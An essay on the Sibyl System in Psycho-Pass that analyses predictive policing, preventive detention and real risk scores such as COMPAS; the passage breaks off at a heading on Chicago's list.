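# The Sibyl System in Psycho-Pass and government by predictive judgment

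## The story and how the Sibyl System works

The Sibyl System is the fictional system that governs Japan in *Psycho-Pass*, a Japanese science-fiction franchise that began as an animated television series in October 2012. The story opens in 2112. Street scanners read the mental state of everyone who walks past, and the system uses the readings to compute and continuously update a profile of each citizen, called a Psycho-Pass. The profile influences a person's schooling, job and choice of partner. It also determines whether the police may confine or kill that person, even if no crime has happened. Citizens believe that an impartial computer makes these judgments.

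Both names are hints. A sibyl was a prophetess in the ancient world, and "Psycho-Pass" in Japanese sounds like "psychopath".

### The works and their makers

The animation studio Production I.G made the series for Fuji TV. Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it under chief director Katsuyuki Motohiro, best known for the live-action police series *Bayside Shakedown*. Gen Urobuchi wrote it with Makoto Fukami and Aya Takaha. Cervelli's *Mindless happiness* reports that the two directors had been developing a police-robot show since 2009, and that the team dropped an early plan for a post-disaster setting because of the earthquake and nuclear disaster of March 2011. *Psycho-Pass Chief Director* (Loo, 2012) reports that Motohiro wanted a charismatic scriptwriter and approached Urobuchi around the time his series *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* aired in early 2011.

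Shiotani stayed with the franchise as it grew. The animated works, in order of release, are:

- *Psycho-Pass* (October 2012 to March 2013), 22 episodes. The police hunt a murderer whom their weapons cannot recognise as a criminal.
- *Psycho-Pass 2* (2014), 11 episodes. A man whom the scanners cannot read asks whether the system can judge itself. The writer Tow Ubukata, whom Anime News Network's *Tow Ubukata* (2015) interviewed about the job, worked on this season.
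- *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (January 2015), which Urobuchi and Fukami wrote. Japan has exported the system to a Southeast Asian state in the middle of a civil war.
- *Psycho-Pass: Sinners of the System* (January to March 2019), three films with separate stories. One concerns a facility that puts confined people to work on nuclear waste.
- *Psycho-Pass 3* (October to December 2019), eight long episodes. Two new officers uncover Bifrost, a secret organisation that gambles on social and political events in the places the system does not see.
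- *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector* (March 2020), a film that finishes the third season's story.
- *Psycho-Pass Providence* (May 2023), a film that introduces a "Conflict Coefficient" for whole communities. It was still the latest instalment in July 2026, as Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, notes.

Some of what fans know about the system's past comes from the franchise's novels, manga, games and official guidebook rather than from the anime.

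Urobuchi's main acknowledged influence is Philip K. Dick. *Emancipation in postmodernity* (Nakamura 2017), a Leiden doctoral thesis, cites interviews in which Urobuchi described wanting to make Dick's world in anime. The obvious source is Dick's 1956 short story "The Minority Report", in which three clairvoyant mutants see crimes in visions and a police unit called Precrime arrests the culprits beforehand. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psycho-Pass* entry singles out the same story. The borrowing is looser than it looks, because Dick's police receive a forecast of a particular crime, whereas the Sibyl System produces a number about a person, which the police act on without any predicted event, victim or date.

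Most of what follows comes from the first season, which is told largely from the viewpoint of Akane Tsunemori, a 20-year-old police recruit with outstanding exam results. She questions the system from her first night at work without ever quite rejecting it. Shinya Kogami works under her command. He held her rank until the murder of a colleague sent his score over the limit, and he is still after the man responsible, Shogo Makishima. Makishima is a well-read killer who prefers to help other people commit murders, and he despises his fellow citizens for letting the system choose their lives. He is criminally asymptomatic, which means his score stays low whatever he does or intends.

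### From scan to score

The system's assessment of a person begins with the Cymatic scan, a remote reading of their mental state. Fixed scanners and patrolling drones scan people all over the city, and nobody has to consent or even notice. Nakamura adds that schools, workplaces and hospitals test people regularly, and that citizens carry small testers to monitor themselves.

As Nakamura remarks, the series gives little detail about how the system and its weapons function. Makishima offers about the only explanation of the scan in the eleventh episode, where he describes it as an analysis of an organism's "force field" that shows how the mind works, but he does not explain the mechanism. Viewers have to accept that the machine can read minds, much as Dick's readers have to accept the mutants.

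According to the fan-edited Psycho-Pass Wiki, a full reading includes a Hue, a Crime Coefficient, a graph of how the profile has changed over time, and a basic social profile.

The Hue shows stress and mental health as a colour, which people describe as clear or clouded. Pure white is perfectly clear, light blue and pink are healthy, medium green and steel blue mean that mental health is getting worse, and black is the worst. Lasting stress and violent urges cloud a Hue, and the mere sight of certain police officers can too. Clouding can also spread from one person to another, which the characters call a Psycho-Hazard and treat much like an outbreak of disease.

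The police rely on the Crime Coefficient, a number the system computes from a person's stress level and other biological readings. Characters treat it as a measure of how prone someone is to commit crime. Nakamura describes it as the probability that a person will commit crimes, while Siddiqui calls it a propensity. It can't be a probability in the ordinary sense, because probabilities stop at 1, or 100 per cent, and Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient* page records a character in season 2 who scores 899. Nobody has shown that a person who scores 200 is twice as likely to offend as one who scores 100. No character states the formula, the units or what kind of crime the number refers to. Because the number rises with stress, it can also rise in a person who means no harm to anyone.

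The limit is 100. Anyone over it becomes a latent criminal, whether or not they have done anything.

Below the limit, a worsening profile is a health problem, treated with counselling or medication. Warnings come before a person is labelled a latent criminal, so it makes sense to seek treatment early. Anyone above the limit is isolated in a rehabilitation facility, and a further judgment determines what role in society they may have afterwards. It is unclear how often people are released. One character, the musician Yayoi Kunizuka, waits in such a facility hoping for release and eventually gets out by joining the police. Another, Shusei Kagari, was labelled at the age of five and is still a latent criminal as an adult.

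The system also scores each city block by averaging the readings of everyone present. An alarm goes off when this average, called the Area Stress Level, climbs too high. According to the wiki, one disturbed person can trigger the alarm by raising the average. That is doubtful for a busy street. If someone with a score of 300 joined 1,000 people with an average score of 40, the average would rise by about a quarter of a point. Either the blocks are very small or the system relies mainly on individual scanners to find disturbed people, and the guides don't make clear which.

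### The Dominator and the people who carry it

The police force, the Public Safety Bureau, belongs to the Ministry of Welfare because this Japan treats crime as a matter of mental health. Officers in its Criminal Investigation Division carry the Dominator, a heavy pistol permanently linked to the Sibyl System.

When an officer points a Dominator at someone, the gun scans that person on the spot and sends the reading to the system, which returns a judgment. The gun then either locks its trigger or sets itself to the permitted level of force, and tells the officer by voice which it has done. The officer decides whether to fire but cannot choose the level of force. Only authorised users can fire a Dominator.

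| Crime Coefficient | What the Dominator does | Someone with such a score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | The trigger stays locked | Akane Tsunemori, 24.7 |
| 100 to 299 | Paralyses the target | Shinya Kogami, 265.8 |
| 300 and above | Kills the target, whose body swells and bursts | Rikako Oryo, a schoolgirl murderer, 472.3 |

The table counts every score from 300 up as lethal, which is the natural reading of the sources. The wiki and Bracher's *The price of peace and the illusion of freedom* both give the bands as "100 to 299" and "over 300". These bands omit a score of exactly 300 and, because scores can have decimals, one such as 299.5. According to the wiki, a third firing mode, the Destroy Decomposer, is reserved for drones, vehicles and other hard targets that have no mind to scan. Nakamura counts it as another way of killing people.

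Scores can change quickly, which is perhaps the most important practical fact about them. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*, a guide to the first episode of the same name, follows Nobuo Okura through a single night. A street scanner flags him, and he runs from treatment and takes a hostage. His coefficient is 126.3 at first and 193.6 when an officer aims at him. The officer fires to paralyse him, but Okura has taken stimulants and the shot doesn't stop him. By the time Kogami has a clear shot, the number is over 300, and the gun kills Okura. Within hours he has gone from a candidate for treatment to a lawful target for execution, and the officers on the scene only read his category from the display, without making any decision that changed it.

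The Dominators depend on their link to the Sibyl System. In the third episode, the officers enter a factory whose owners have cut it off from outside networks, and the weapons are useless there.

Ordinary citizens cannot change the limits of 100 and 300, but whoever runs the system can. Late in the first season, Tsunemori bargains with the system for a Dominator that will stay in paralysing mode whatever the target's score. Siddiqui describes an opposite case in *First Inspector*, where the system sets aside its own rules and orders an officer to kill a man called Koichi Azusawa. The wiki puts Azusawa's score at 288.95, which should mean paralysis. The officer refuses and the system gives way.

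Two kinds of officer carry the Dominator. An Inspector has a clear profile and gives the orders. An Enforcer is a latent criminal whom the Bureau lets out of confinement to hunt other latent criminals, and who may not move about freely off duty. Nobuchika Ginoza, the senior Inspector in Tsunemori's unit, tells her on her first night to think of Enforcers as hunting dogs and not as people like herself. If an Enforcer gets out of hand, the Inspector can shoot him, and the Dominator will fire because an Enforcer's Crime Coefficient is by definition over 100.

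This arrangement is cruel, but it is meant to protect Inspectors. Detective work requires thinking like a criminal, which can raise a person's crime coefficient. Joji Saiga, a retired professor, lectured investigators on criminal psychology until some of his students' coefficients rose. The Bureau therefore leaves this kind of thinking to Enforcers, whose coefficients are already high. Some Inspectors still become Enforcers, as Kogami did and as Ginoza does by the end of the season. Siddiqui finds it ironic that Enforcers are often more relaxed than Inspectors, who live in fear of their next reading.

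Tsunemori, for her part, is shocked to find that Tomomi Masaoka, a kindly older Enforcer with a score above 120, seems quite normal.

Bracher describes the court system as obsolete. The reading replaces a trial, and the officer carries out the sentence on the spot.

### Why Japan accepted it

Siddiqui stresses that the Sibyl System came out of the society's own wish for stability while the rest of the world was at war. *Psycho-Pass*, an article in the Indonesian journal *Retorik*, describes a world in which many countries are in civil war, no authority can hold power for long, the United Nations has been dissolved, and only Japan looks safe and prosperous, at least at a glance.

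Aparisi-França (2020) writes in *No Rest for the Wicked* that Japan adopted the Sibyl System in the twenty-second century, after its economy collapsed. The entertainment site Game Rant, drawing on the official guidebook, writes that the system began between 2030 and 2049 as a labour ministry supercomputer for making employment aptitude tests more efficient. In this account, it was applied to crime later, once the scans were found to yield a crime coefficient, and the authorities received an improved version between 2090 and 2100.

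The two dates conflict, and the guidebook's fits the story better. Kagari is a young man in 2112 and got his label at five, so somebody must have been scoring children before the turn of the century. Aparisi-França may be dating when the system took over everything rather than when it began. Game Rant is not a scholarly source, but if its account is right, people had used the system as a careers service for decades before it could condemn them, which helps explain why they accepted it.

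The Sibyl System promised safety and a suitable job, and on the surface it delivered both. Serious crime fell sharply. Cervelli describes a country that feeds itself on genetically modified "hyper-oats", which machines grow in an almost empty countryside, while a population one tenth of its former size lives crowded into the cities. Armed drones along the borders keep foreigners out. Citizens are very well off compared with the ruined world outside, which they hear about but never visit and which is their only point of comparison. In the thirteenth episode, the official view appears as the old utilitarian formula of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

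The guidebooks also mention a rival system, the Panopticon, which would have monitored traffic and economic activity. It was named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. Game Rant says the economics ministry proposed it in the early days of the Sibyl System, while Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Panopticon* page describes it as a later replacement. In both accounts, it failed. If the public saw it fail, they would have had one more reason to stay with the Sibyl System, which worked.

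Restricting knowledge also helped people accept the system. The government bans the study of history, and the system did away with universities. *Jonathan Clements asks* (Clements, 2016) quotes Urobuchi calling this society a utopia where people "become happy by putting a lid on knowledge". He and Motohiro both resisted the word dystopia. Nakamura translates interviews in which Urobuchi describes people whom control saves and makes happy, and Motohiro insists that the control is not stressful. The Enforcers might disagree, but this matches how the series shows most citizens feeling.

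Late in the first season, Tsunemori learns that the Sibyl System is a network of living human brains. The citizens who accepted the system were never told this. The brains come from criminally asymptomatic people like Makishima, whom the system recruits instead of punishing.

By then the hunt for Makishima is nearly over. He has supplied criminals with helmets that copy bystanders' low scores, so they can kill in public without setting off an alarm. He has murdered Tsunemori's friend in front of her while her Dominator stayed locked. He refuses a place among the brains, escapes, and plans an attack on the food supply. Kogami leaves the police to go after him and kills him, against Tsunemori's wishes and the system's orders. Tsunemori keeps the secret and stays in her job. She tells the brains that someone will one day switch them off, but concedes that society as it stands could not hold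 together without them.

Two terms from political theory help explain her position. Algocracy is government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule, as distinct from the power to do so.

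## Judging people by what they might do

The Sibyl System governs by predictive judgment, which means treating people according to what someone expects them to do, not what they have done. Real states do a little of this too, as when courts refuse bail to defendants they consider dangerous or health authorities confine people who may be infectious. In *Psycho-Pass*, unusually, the police can fire on the basis of the forecast alone, without an act, accusation or trial.

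People can easily confuse predictive judgment with the more familiar practices of diagnosis, suspicion, quarantine and punishment. A diagnosis identifies a condition that someone has now, and it can be correct even if the patient never harms anybody. Suspicion is a reason to investigate. A detective who suspects a man of planning a robbery may question him, and the man's answers may clear him. Quarantine restricts people to protect others, without blaming them, and it should end when the danger does. Punishment is imposed for a wrong that someone has already committed, and it carries blame.

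The Crime Coefficient supports, at most, a diagnosis. Nakamura compares the Psycho-Pass to blood pressure, a present condition that also affects the odds of a later heart attack. But doctors had to establish that link by following patients, and nobody in the series shows that distressed people go on to commit crimes. Sanchez (2018), in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*, cites real-world research that found little support for the idea that mental illness makes people violent, and that pointed to other risk factors such as substance abuse and family history. Sanchez concludes that this society "criminalizes people instead of actions". A high score might justify acting on suspicion by sending someone to ask how the person is coping.

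The Dominator goes much further. Paralysing people and locking them up somewhat resembles quarantine, except that few of them get out. Sanchez describes a scene in which Kogami tells Kunizuka, the musician, that latent criminals rarely improve enough to return to their old lives. The isolation can even make them worse, and Kunizuka could not play her guitar throughout her confinement.

Killing is even harder to classify, because it resembles capital punishment but the target may have committed no crime. The meaning of a lethal score is also uncertain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says it suggests an immediate threat, while Min, in *Psycho-Pass Newbie Recap*, takes it to mean that the person is beyond rehabilitation. These claims are very different, since someone can be an immediate threat and still recover. In the first episode, a character with a lethal score of over 300 recovers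 within minutes.

### The hostage case

Nobuo Okura, whose score climbs from treatable to lethal in one night, has committed no crime when a street scanner flags him for a forest-green Hue. He runs, takes a woman named Chika Shimazu hostage and hides in a district where homeless people live. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, he tells her that he has done everything by the book and tried never to bother anyone. He says that one detector has ended his chances of a job or a marriage, so he will do whatever he wants and kill anyone he dislikes. He then assaults her.

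The system may have foreseen this crime or caused it. Siddiqui writes that Okura goes ahead with a crime he was going to commit anyway, but also observes that the label of latent criminal often works as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Okura's speech mostly supports the second reading, because he gives the label as his reason. However, he also says that he has always wanted to do something like this and has restrained himself until now. The scanner may well have picked up something real in him, but it did not pick up his restraint, which had apparently held for his whole adult life and gave way on the day he was flagged.

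Kogami kills Okura in front of his hostage, Shimazu, whose own score has risen from 110 to 162.9. When Tomomi Masaoka, the older Enforcer, points his Dominator at Shimazu, Akane Tsunemori stops him. Shimazu screams, falls down a flight of stairs and ends up among spilled fuel cans with Kogami standing over her. Her score passes 300, and his Dominator switches to lethal mode.

Tsunemori shouts that Shimazu is the victim. Kogami had told Tsunemori earlier that night that she could shoot him if she disliked the way he worked, and she now does, paralysing him. She then talks to Shimazu, who is holding a lighter, until Shimazu puts it down and her score falls below the lethal range. Nobuchika Ginoza, the senior Inspector, walks in, paralyses Shimazu without asking anything and tells Tsunemori to write a report.

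If a fellow Inspector had been about to kill Shimazu, and not an Enforcer, Tsunemori's trigger would have stayed locked.

Shimazu's case shows the difference between three things that the Crime Coefficient treats as one: a passing mental state, a lasting disposition and a future act. Her terror is a passing state, which began that evening and was fading within minutes. A disposition is what someone tends to do across many situations, and an evening with a kidnapper is very poor evidence of that. A future act requires still more, including an opportunity and a decision. Ginoza calls Enforcers "people of bankrupt character", which is a claim about disposition, but his evidence comes from a scanner that reads mental states. Some states do last, and a person who is furious every day for ten years probably has a disposition to anger, but a single reading cannot distinguish that person from someone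 reacting to one terrible night.

The woman was panicking and holding a lighter near spilled fuel, which could have killed everyone in the room, so the police had good reason to act. But the danger came from her fear, much of which the police had caused by blowing a man apart in front of her and then aiming at her. As Aparisi-França points out, a confrontation with the police greatly increases a civilian's chance of becoming a latent criminal. Calming her down removed the danger, and the only person harmed in the process was Kogami, who had to recover from being shot.

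### The murder the Dominator does not stop

Shimazu planned no harm but had a lethal score. The eleventh episode presents the opposite case in Shogo Makishima, whose score stays low whatever he intends. He has taken Tsunemori's friend Yuki Funahara hostage, and when Tsunemori catches up with them alone, her Dominator measures his coefficient at 48 and will not fire.

Makishima hands Tsunemori a hunting gun, an old-fashioned weapon she can fire without anyone's permission, and tells her to kill him or watch her friend Funahara die. She fires and misses. Viewers still disagree about why. The review blog Lost in Anime interprets the miss as deliberate because she could not bear to take a life, while Random Curiosity's *「聖者の晩餐」 (Seija no Bansan)* attributes it to the recoil of a kind of gun she had probably never fired. As Makishima gets ready to cut Funahara's throat, Tsunemori's Dominator reads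 out his score, which falls to zero.

The scanner is pointed at the right man and nothing blocks it, but its measurement is badly wrong. Random Curiosity argues that the score doesn't account for will, which is why Makishima passes while harmless people like Masaoka don't. One commenter there guessed that the score depends on guilt, so a man who sees nothing wrong in murder stays clear. The series never confirms this, but any measure based on stress will be unreliable for someone who finds killing relaxing.

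| Person | Crime Coefficient | What they are doing | What the Dominator permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chika Shimazu | Over 300 | Panicking after a kidnapping | Killing her |
| Tomomi Masaoka | Over 120 | Showing a new colleague around | Paralysing him |
| Shogo Makishima | 48, falling to 0 | Murdering a hostage | Nothing |

The scanner misses people who can hurt others without being troubled by it, and they are the people it is most important for a crime forecast to identify. A defender of the Sibyl System could reply that every method makes mistakes and that people like Makishima are extremely rare. That would be a reasonable reply if the scanner missed people at random.

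Three episodes later, Makishima's helmets let anyone who wears one go undetected in the same way. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Sweet Poison* describes a man in a helmet who kills the staff of a pharmacy and leaves with the drugs without setting off the alarm. He then beats a woman, Hiroko Fuji, to death with a hammer in the street, in front of a crowd, several police drones and a scanner. The crowd watches, and some people film it. Lost in Anime compares them to deer that were raised without predators and have lost the instinct to fear wolves. Tsunemori admits that the police have no way to deal with crimes like this.

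The helmet copies the low score of an innocent bystander. This is gaming, which means changing the measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure. Makishima's low score, by contrast, comes from his own mind.

Kogami solves the case with old-fashioned detective work. He reasons that such a public murder must have had a personal motive, and the police find Junmei Ito, who had a grudge against the victim. Ito's helmet copies a score of 32 from Tsunemori but 282.6 from Kogami, so it doesn't protect him when the score it copies is an Enforcer's. A Dominator would then fire at the murderer, which is the result the police want, but it would do so because of the score of a man standing nearby.

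As the helmets spread, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Town Where Sulfur Falls*, footage of the killings circulates online, more criminals attack people in the open, and ordinary citizens take violent revenge in the name of self-defence. The population had relied on a single number and had no alternative when it failed. Kogami works out that the riots are a diversion to draw the police away from the government's tower.

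The criminologist Mark A. Wood treats this dependence as the subject of the whole series. His *Algorithmic Tyranny* (2019), which Siddiqui summarises, borrows the idea of a "measurable type" from John Cheney-Lippold's book *We Are Data*, meaning a category that a computer can apply because someone has defined it as a pattern in data. A scanner classifies anyone who fits the pattern as a criminal, and a crime that it does not register does not officially count as a crime. Wood uses "algorithmic tyranny" for a society in which algorithms make the overwhelming majority of classifications and crime is reduced to a measurable type. He also stresses that algorithms can be criminogenic, meaning that they can produce crime, as Okura's label arguably did.

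Wood's reading fits the hammer murder well, since the drones and scanner do not respond to it. It is less convincing about the people. Everyone who sees Fuji die knows it is murder, and Tsunemori never doubts that Makishima is a murderer. The official category has changed what the police can do about murder, but they still recognize it. Wood's article also argues for using science fiction to teach and think about criminology, so it offers no evidence about how often real algorithms do this.

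### The case for acting on forecasts

So far the system looks indefensible, but the cases above are mostly about a bad instrument. The argument for acting on forecasts does not depend on this particular scanner, and many people accept some version of it. It has four premises:

1. Some serious crimes are foreseeable.
2. Preventing them costs less than the harm they would do.
3. The forecast about this person is good enough to act on.
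4. The state may make this person bear the cost.

If all four are true, the state may interfere with someone who has done nothing yet. This argument is hard to dismiss outright. If a man buys a knife, writes down his neighbour's name and tells his brother that he will kill her on Friday, almost everyone would think the police should act before then.

A forecast about a person is partly a forecast about decisions they have not made yet, and people can change their minds. *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof* (Corrado, 2019) objects on these grounds to a preventive curfew, which restricts people who might well choose, despite the pressures on them, not to commit a crime. Forecasting is still possible, because people are often quite predictable, but warning or persuading someone should come first, since both leave the decision with that person. Nobody warned Okura or tried to persuade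 him, and he learned instead that his life was over.

Self-fulfilling labels also make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose that scanners flag 1,000 people, of whom 100 would have committed a crime if left alone. The others lose their jobs and marriages because of the label, and 200 of them turn to crime as a result. Anyone who checks the records will find 300 offenders and conclude that the scanner was right three times as often as it was. If the police lock up all 1,000, nobody can check the forecasts, because neither the harmless people nor the would-be offenders will commit crimes outside. There is evidence on how often real risk scores are wrong, but the Sibyl System makes its own error rate almost impossible to know.

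The simplest test multiplies the probability of a crime by the harm it would do, and favors prevention if the result is greater than the burden prevention imposes. If one flagged person in ten would go on to commit an assault, the police have to confine ten people to prevent one assault. Preventing the assault might justify holding all ten for an evening, but not for life.

The lethal mode is hard to justify even on generous assumptions. If the target would certainly kill one person, then *p* is 1, and *H* and *C* are each one life. The two sides are equal, so shooting is justified only if the target's life counts for less than the victim's. In ordinary self-defence, the attack is a reason to favour the victim. A latent criminal has not attacked anyone, so favouring the victim requires some other reason, and a high score doesn't provide one.

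The Crime Coefficient also does not specify a crime, so *H* cannot be filled in. Real courts have interpreted dangerousness very broadly when nobody specified the harm. Corrado discusses Michael Jones, who stole a leather jacket and went to a psychiatric institution after pleading insanity. He was still there eight years later, although he would have served less time if convicted. In 1983 the US Supreme Court allowed the detention to continue and held that a non-violent property crime could be evidence of dangerousness.

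In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence requires the state to prove that the defendant did a particular thing. A latent criminal has no such protection. There is no alleged act to disprove, and sincerely intending no harm is irrelevant. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, whom Corrado quotes, similarly observed that people in preventive confinement can do little to get reclassified once officials have found them dangerous. Shimazu did lower her score, but only by calming down, and her innocence had no effect on it.

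Governments can avoid the presumption of innocence by calling confinement something other than punishment. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges jail defendants before trial if they considered them dangerous. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, classed this detention as regulation, so the limits on punishment did not apply. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, called such laws "consistent with the usages of tyranny". The Japan of *Psycho-Pass* does the same on a much larger scale by putting its police under the Ministry of Welfare.

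Corrado argues that the amount of proof required of the state should depend on the burden its action imposes and who bears it, regardless of what the action is called or whether anyone intends the person to suffer. He concedes that this is controversial, but it seems right, at least for severe measures, because someone confined for life loses the same years in a clinic as in a prison.

The best argument for preventive confinement is the comparison with quarantine. Most of us think the state may isolate people with a dangerous infection even if they are blameless. Defenders of preventive confinement argue that, if so, the state may also confine blameless people who are likely to commit crimes.

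Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, considers six reasons for thinking preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in some respect, and rejects all of them. The predictions behind detention can be self-fulfilling, but so can those behind quarantine, when officials confine healthy people with infected ones and the healthy people catch the disease. Detention carries a stigma, but so does HIV, and sick people don't deserve to be confined any more than detainees deserve their extra confinement.

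Douglas's argument is about detaining offenders who have already served whatever punishment they deserved, whereas the Sibyl System confines people who have never offended, including Shusei Kagari at the age of five. Douglas deliberately gives up the most obvious advantage of his position by assuming, for the sake of argument, that offenders have not lost any rights by offending. This makes his comparison between detention and quarantine easier to extend to latent criminals than it first appears. However, he only denies that detention is *always* worse than quarantine, and leaves open that it may usually be worse.

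The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso go further. They believe that nobody has the kind of free will that would make punishment deserved, and they want to replace punishment with something like quarantine. Corrado quotes them admitting that this could mean detaining someone who has not yet been violent, if serious violence were very likely and milder measures such as monitoring or drug treatment were unavailable. They add that virtually everyone would accept detention under some conditions.

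They are probably right about that, but the Sibyl System doesn't meet their conditions. The scores don't identify a serious crime or measure its likelihood, and milder measures are often available. A conversation was enough with Shimazu. Quarantine also doesn't permit killing the patient.

A further difficulty is that a contagious patient cannot decide not to be contagious. Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, asks why people who accept many other limits on their liberty for the common good find the power to confine the dangerous especially fearsome. The trouble, as his title suggests, is that guilt justifies punishment and severe illness can justify commitment, but some dangerous people are neither guilty nor ill. Corrado notes that American courts applying sexual predator laws require evidence that a person cannot control their behaviour, as well as evidence that they are dangerous.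 The Sibyl System avoids the problem by treating everyone over 100 as ill. The story partly supports this, because clouded Hues do spread from person to person. But contagion would justify only separating people for a while, with an apology, and it would apply just as much to a frightened victim as to a violent man.

Corrado also objects to placing the burden on the individual because a neighbourhood that can control its unemployed young men cheaply with a curfew has little reason to do anything about unemployment. Citizens under the Sibyl System likewise have little reason to reduce the stress that raises people's scores. Some of that stress comes from constant scanning and the fear of a bad result, but the person who breaks down under it bears all the consequences.

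### If the forecasts were perfect

If the scanner never made a mistake, Makishima would read as a murderer, Shimazu would read as harmless, and nobody could fake a score. Most of the objections so far would be weaker, but which would still hold?

Even a perfect forecast of murder is useful only if it means that a man will kill unless someone intervenes. If he will kill whatever anybody does, the police cannot stop him and the Dominator is pointless. But if a conversation, a locked door and a bullet would each prevent the murder, the forecast gives no reason to choose the bullet. A perfect scanner would make killing him harder to justify, because the police would have time to try something gentler and could scan him again to see whether it had worked.

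Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956) centers on a similar problem. John Anderton, the head of the Precrime police, reads a forecast that he will murder a man he has never heard of. Reading it gives him a reason not to, which changes what he is going to do, and later he changes his mind again. Anderton at least knows what to avoid, which Okura could not learn from his score. The series acknowledges its debt in a conversation, described in Random Curiosity's *「硫黄降る街」 (Iou Furu Machi)*, where Makishima says he prefers Dick to George Orwell and William Gibson.

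Siddiqui relates the legal scholar William MacNeil's reading of Precrime in *Minority Report*, Steven Spielberg's film of the story. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had described law as a prediction of what courts will do. In MacNeil's reading, Precrime instead predicts the facts and bypasses the courts, so legal rules no longer have a role. The Sibyl System also bypasses the courts, but it judges people without predicting the facts of a particular crime.

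Even a perfectly accurate prediction does not make someone blameworthy for a crime he has not committed. If the police stop a man on Thursday from committing a murder on Friday, he does not deserve what a murderer deserves. Stopping him may be right, but branding him a criminal for life punishes him for something that never happened.

Corrado also objects that prevention takes away choices that would have defined a person's character. This is less persuasive when the forecast is certain. A man's interest in deciding whether to commit murder doesn't outweigh his neighbour's life, and if the police know that he is about to do it, they should physically stop him. The objection is much stronger against a label that lasts for decades and also takes away his work, his marriage and thousands of choices that would have harmed nobody.

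Finally, a forecast cannot determine what ought to count as a crime. Corrado asks whether a system built on dangerousness would need defined offences at all, and points out that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union until 1958 and China until 1997 let courts punish acts that no law specifically prohibited if they were analogous to acts that a law did prohibit. Citizens who know the law can obey it, but they cannot know how to comply with a Crime Coefficient, even a perfectly accurate one, until someone has said which crimes it covers.

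## How well real risk scores predict crime

Researchers have often checked real risk scores against what people go on to do, which nobody in *Psycho-Pass* does with Crime Coefficients. The results depend on both the test and how common the crime is among the people tested. When a crime is rare, even an excellent test will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### An imaginary scanner

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a scanner covers 12 million people, about the population of Japan in the series if it has shrunk to a tenth of today's. One in 10,000 of them, or 1,200 people, will commit grave violence within a year. The scanner correctly flags 99 per cent of those 1,200 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

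It catches 1,188 of the 1,200. But 1 per cent of the other 11,998,800 people is 119,988, so the police end up with 121,176 names, and only about one in 100 belongs to a future attacker. Fewer false alarms would help, but the improvement has to be enormous:

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 119,988 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 12,000 | 9% |
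| 0.01% | about 1,200 | just under 50% |
| 0.001% | about 120 | 91% |

For half the flags to be right, the scanner can wrongly flag only one harmless person in 10,100. In general, if *b* is the share of people who will commit the crime (the base rate), *s* the share of those people the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). This is a half when *f* roughly equals *b*, which means false alarms have to be about as rare as the crime.

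Constant scanning increases the number of harmless people flagged. If the scanner tested everyone once a day, wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless people each time, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 430,000 harmless people at least once in a year. Real errors would probably cluster on the same anxious people, so fewer people would be flagged, but they would suffer it repeatedly.

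A flagged person in the first version of the example is still about 100 times as likely as the average citizen to attack someone. That higher risk might justify a phone call, but it is a very poor reason to shoot anyone.

### COMPAS and the fairness dispute

Courts mostly score people the police have already arrested. Reoffending is common in this group, so a much larger share of the people flagged do reoffend. The best-known tool for this is COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe. It uses criminal records and a long questionnaire to give defendants risk scores from 1 to 10.

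In May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61 per cent did. For violent crime the figure was only 20 per cent. The errors also differed by race:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
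|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Did reoffend, but had a lower-risk label | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a higher-risk label, and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk label as white defendants who also did not reoffend. Northpointe replied in July 2016 that a higher-risk label predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, as the third row shows.

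Both were right about the numbers, and the conflict between them has a mathematical cause. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. A test catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of its flags are right in each. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, including 120 of the 700 who will not reoffend. The false-alarm rates are therefore 40 per cent and 17 per cent, even though a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups.

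Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved general versions of this result. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot be equally trustworthy for both and also have the same rates of both kinds of error. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and more data cannot settle the question. A judge reading a score has good reason to care about Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who would not reoffend will care about ProPublica's.

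Neither measure corrects for the fact that COMPAS studies count arrests or charges, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The economist Matias Barenstein also found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate but hardly changed the error rates that started the argument.

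COMPAS stayed in use after the dispute. In *State v. Loomis*, in July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider the scores as long as they received written warnings about the tool's limits. Northpointe changed its name to Equivant the next year and kept selling COMPAS.

### Chicago's list

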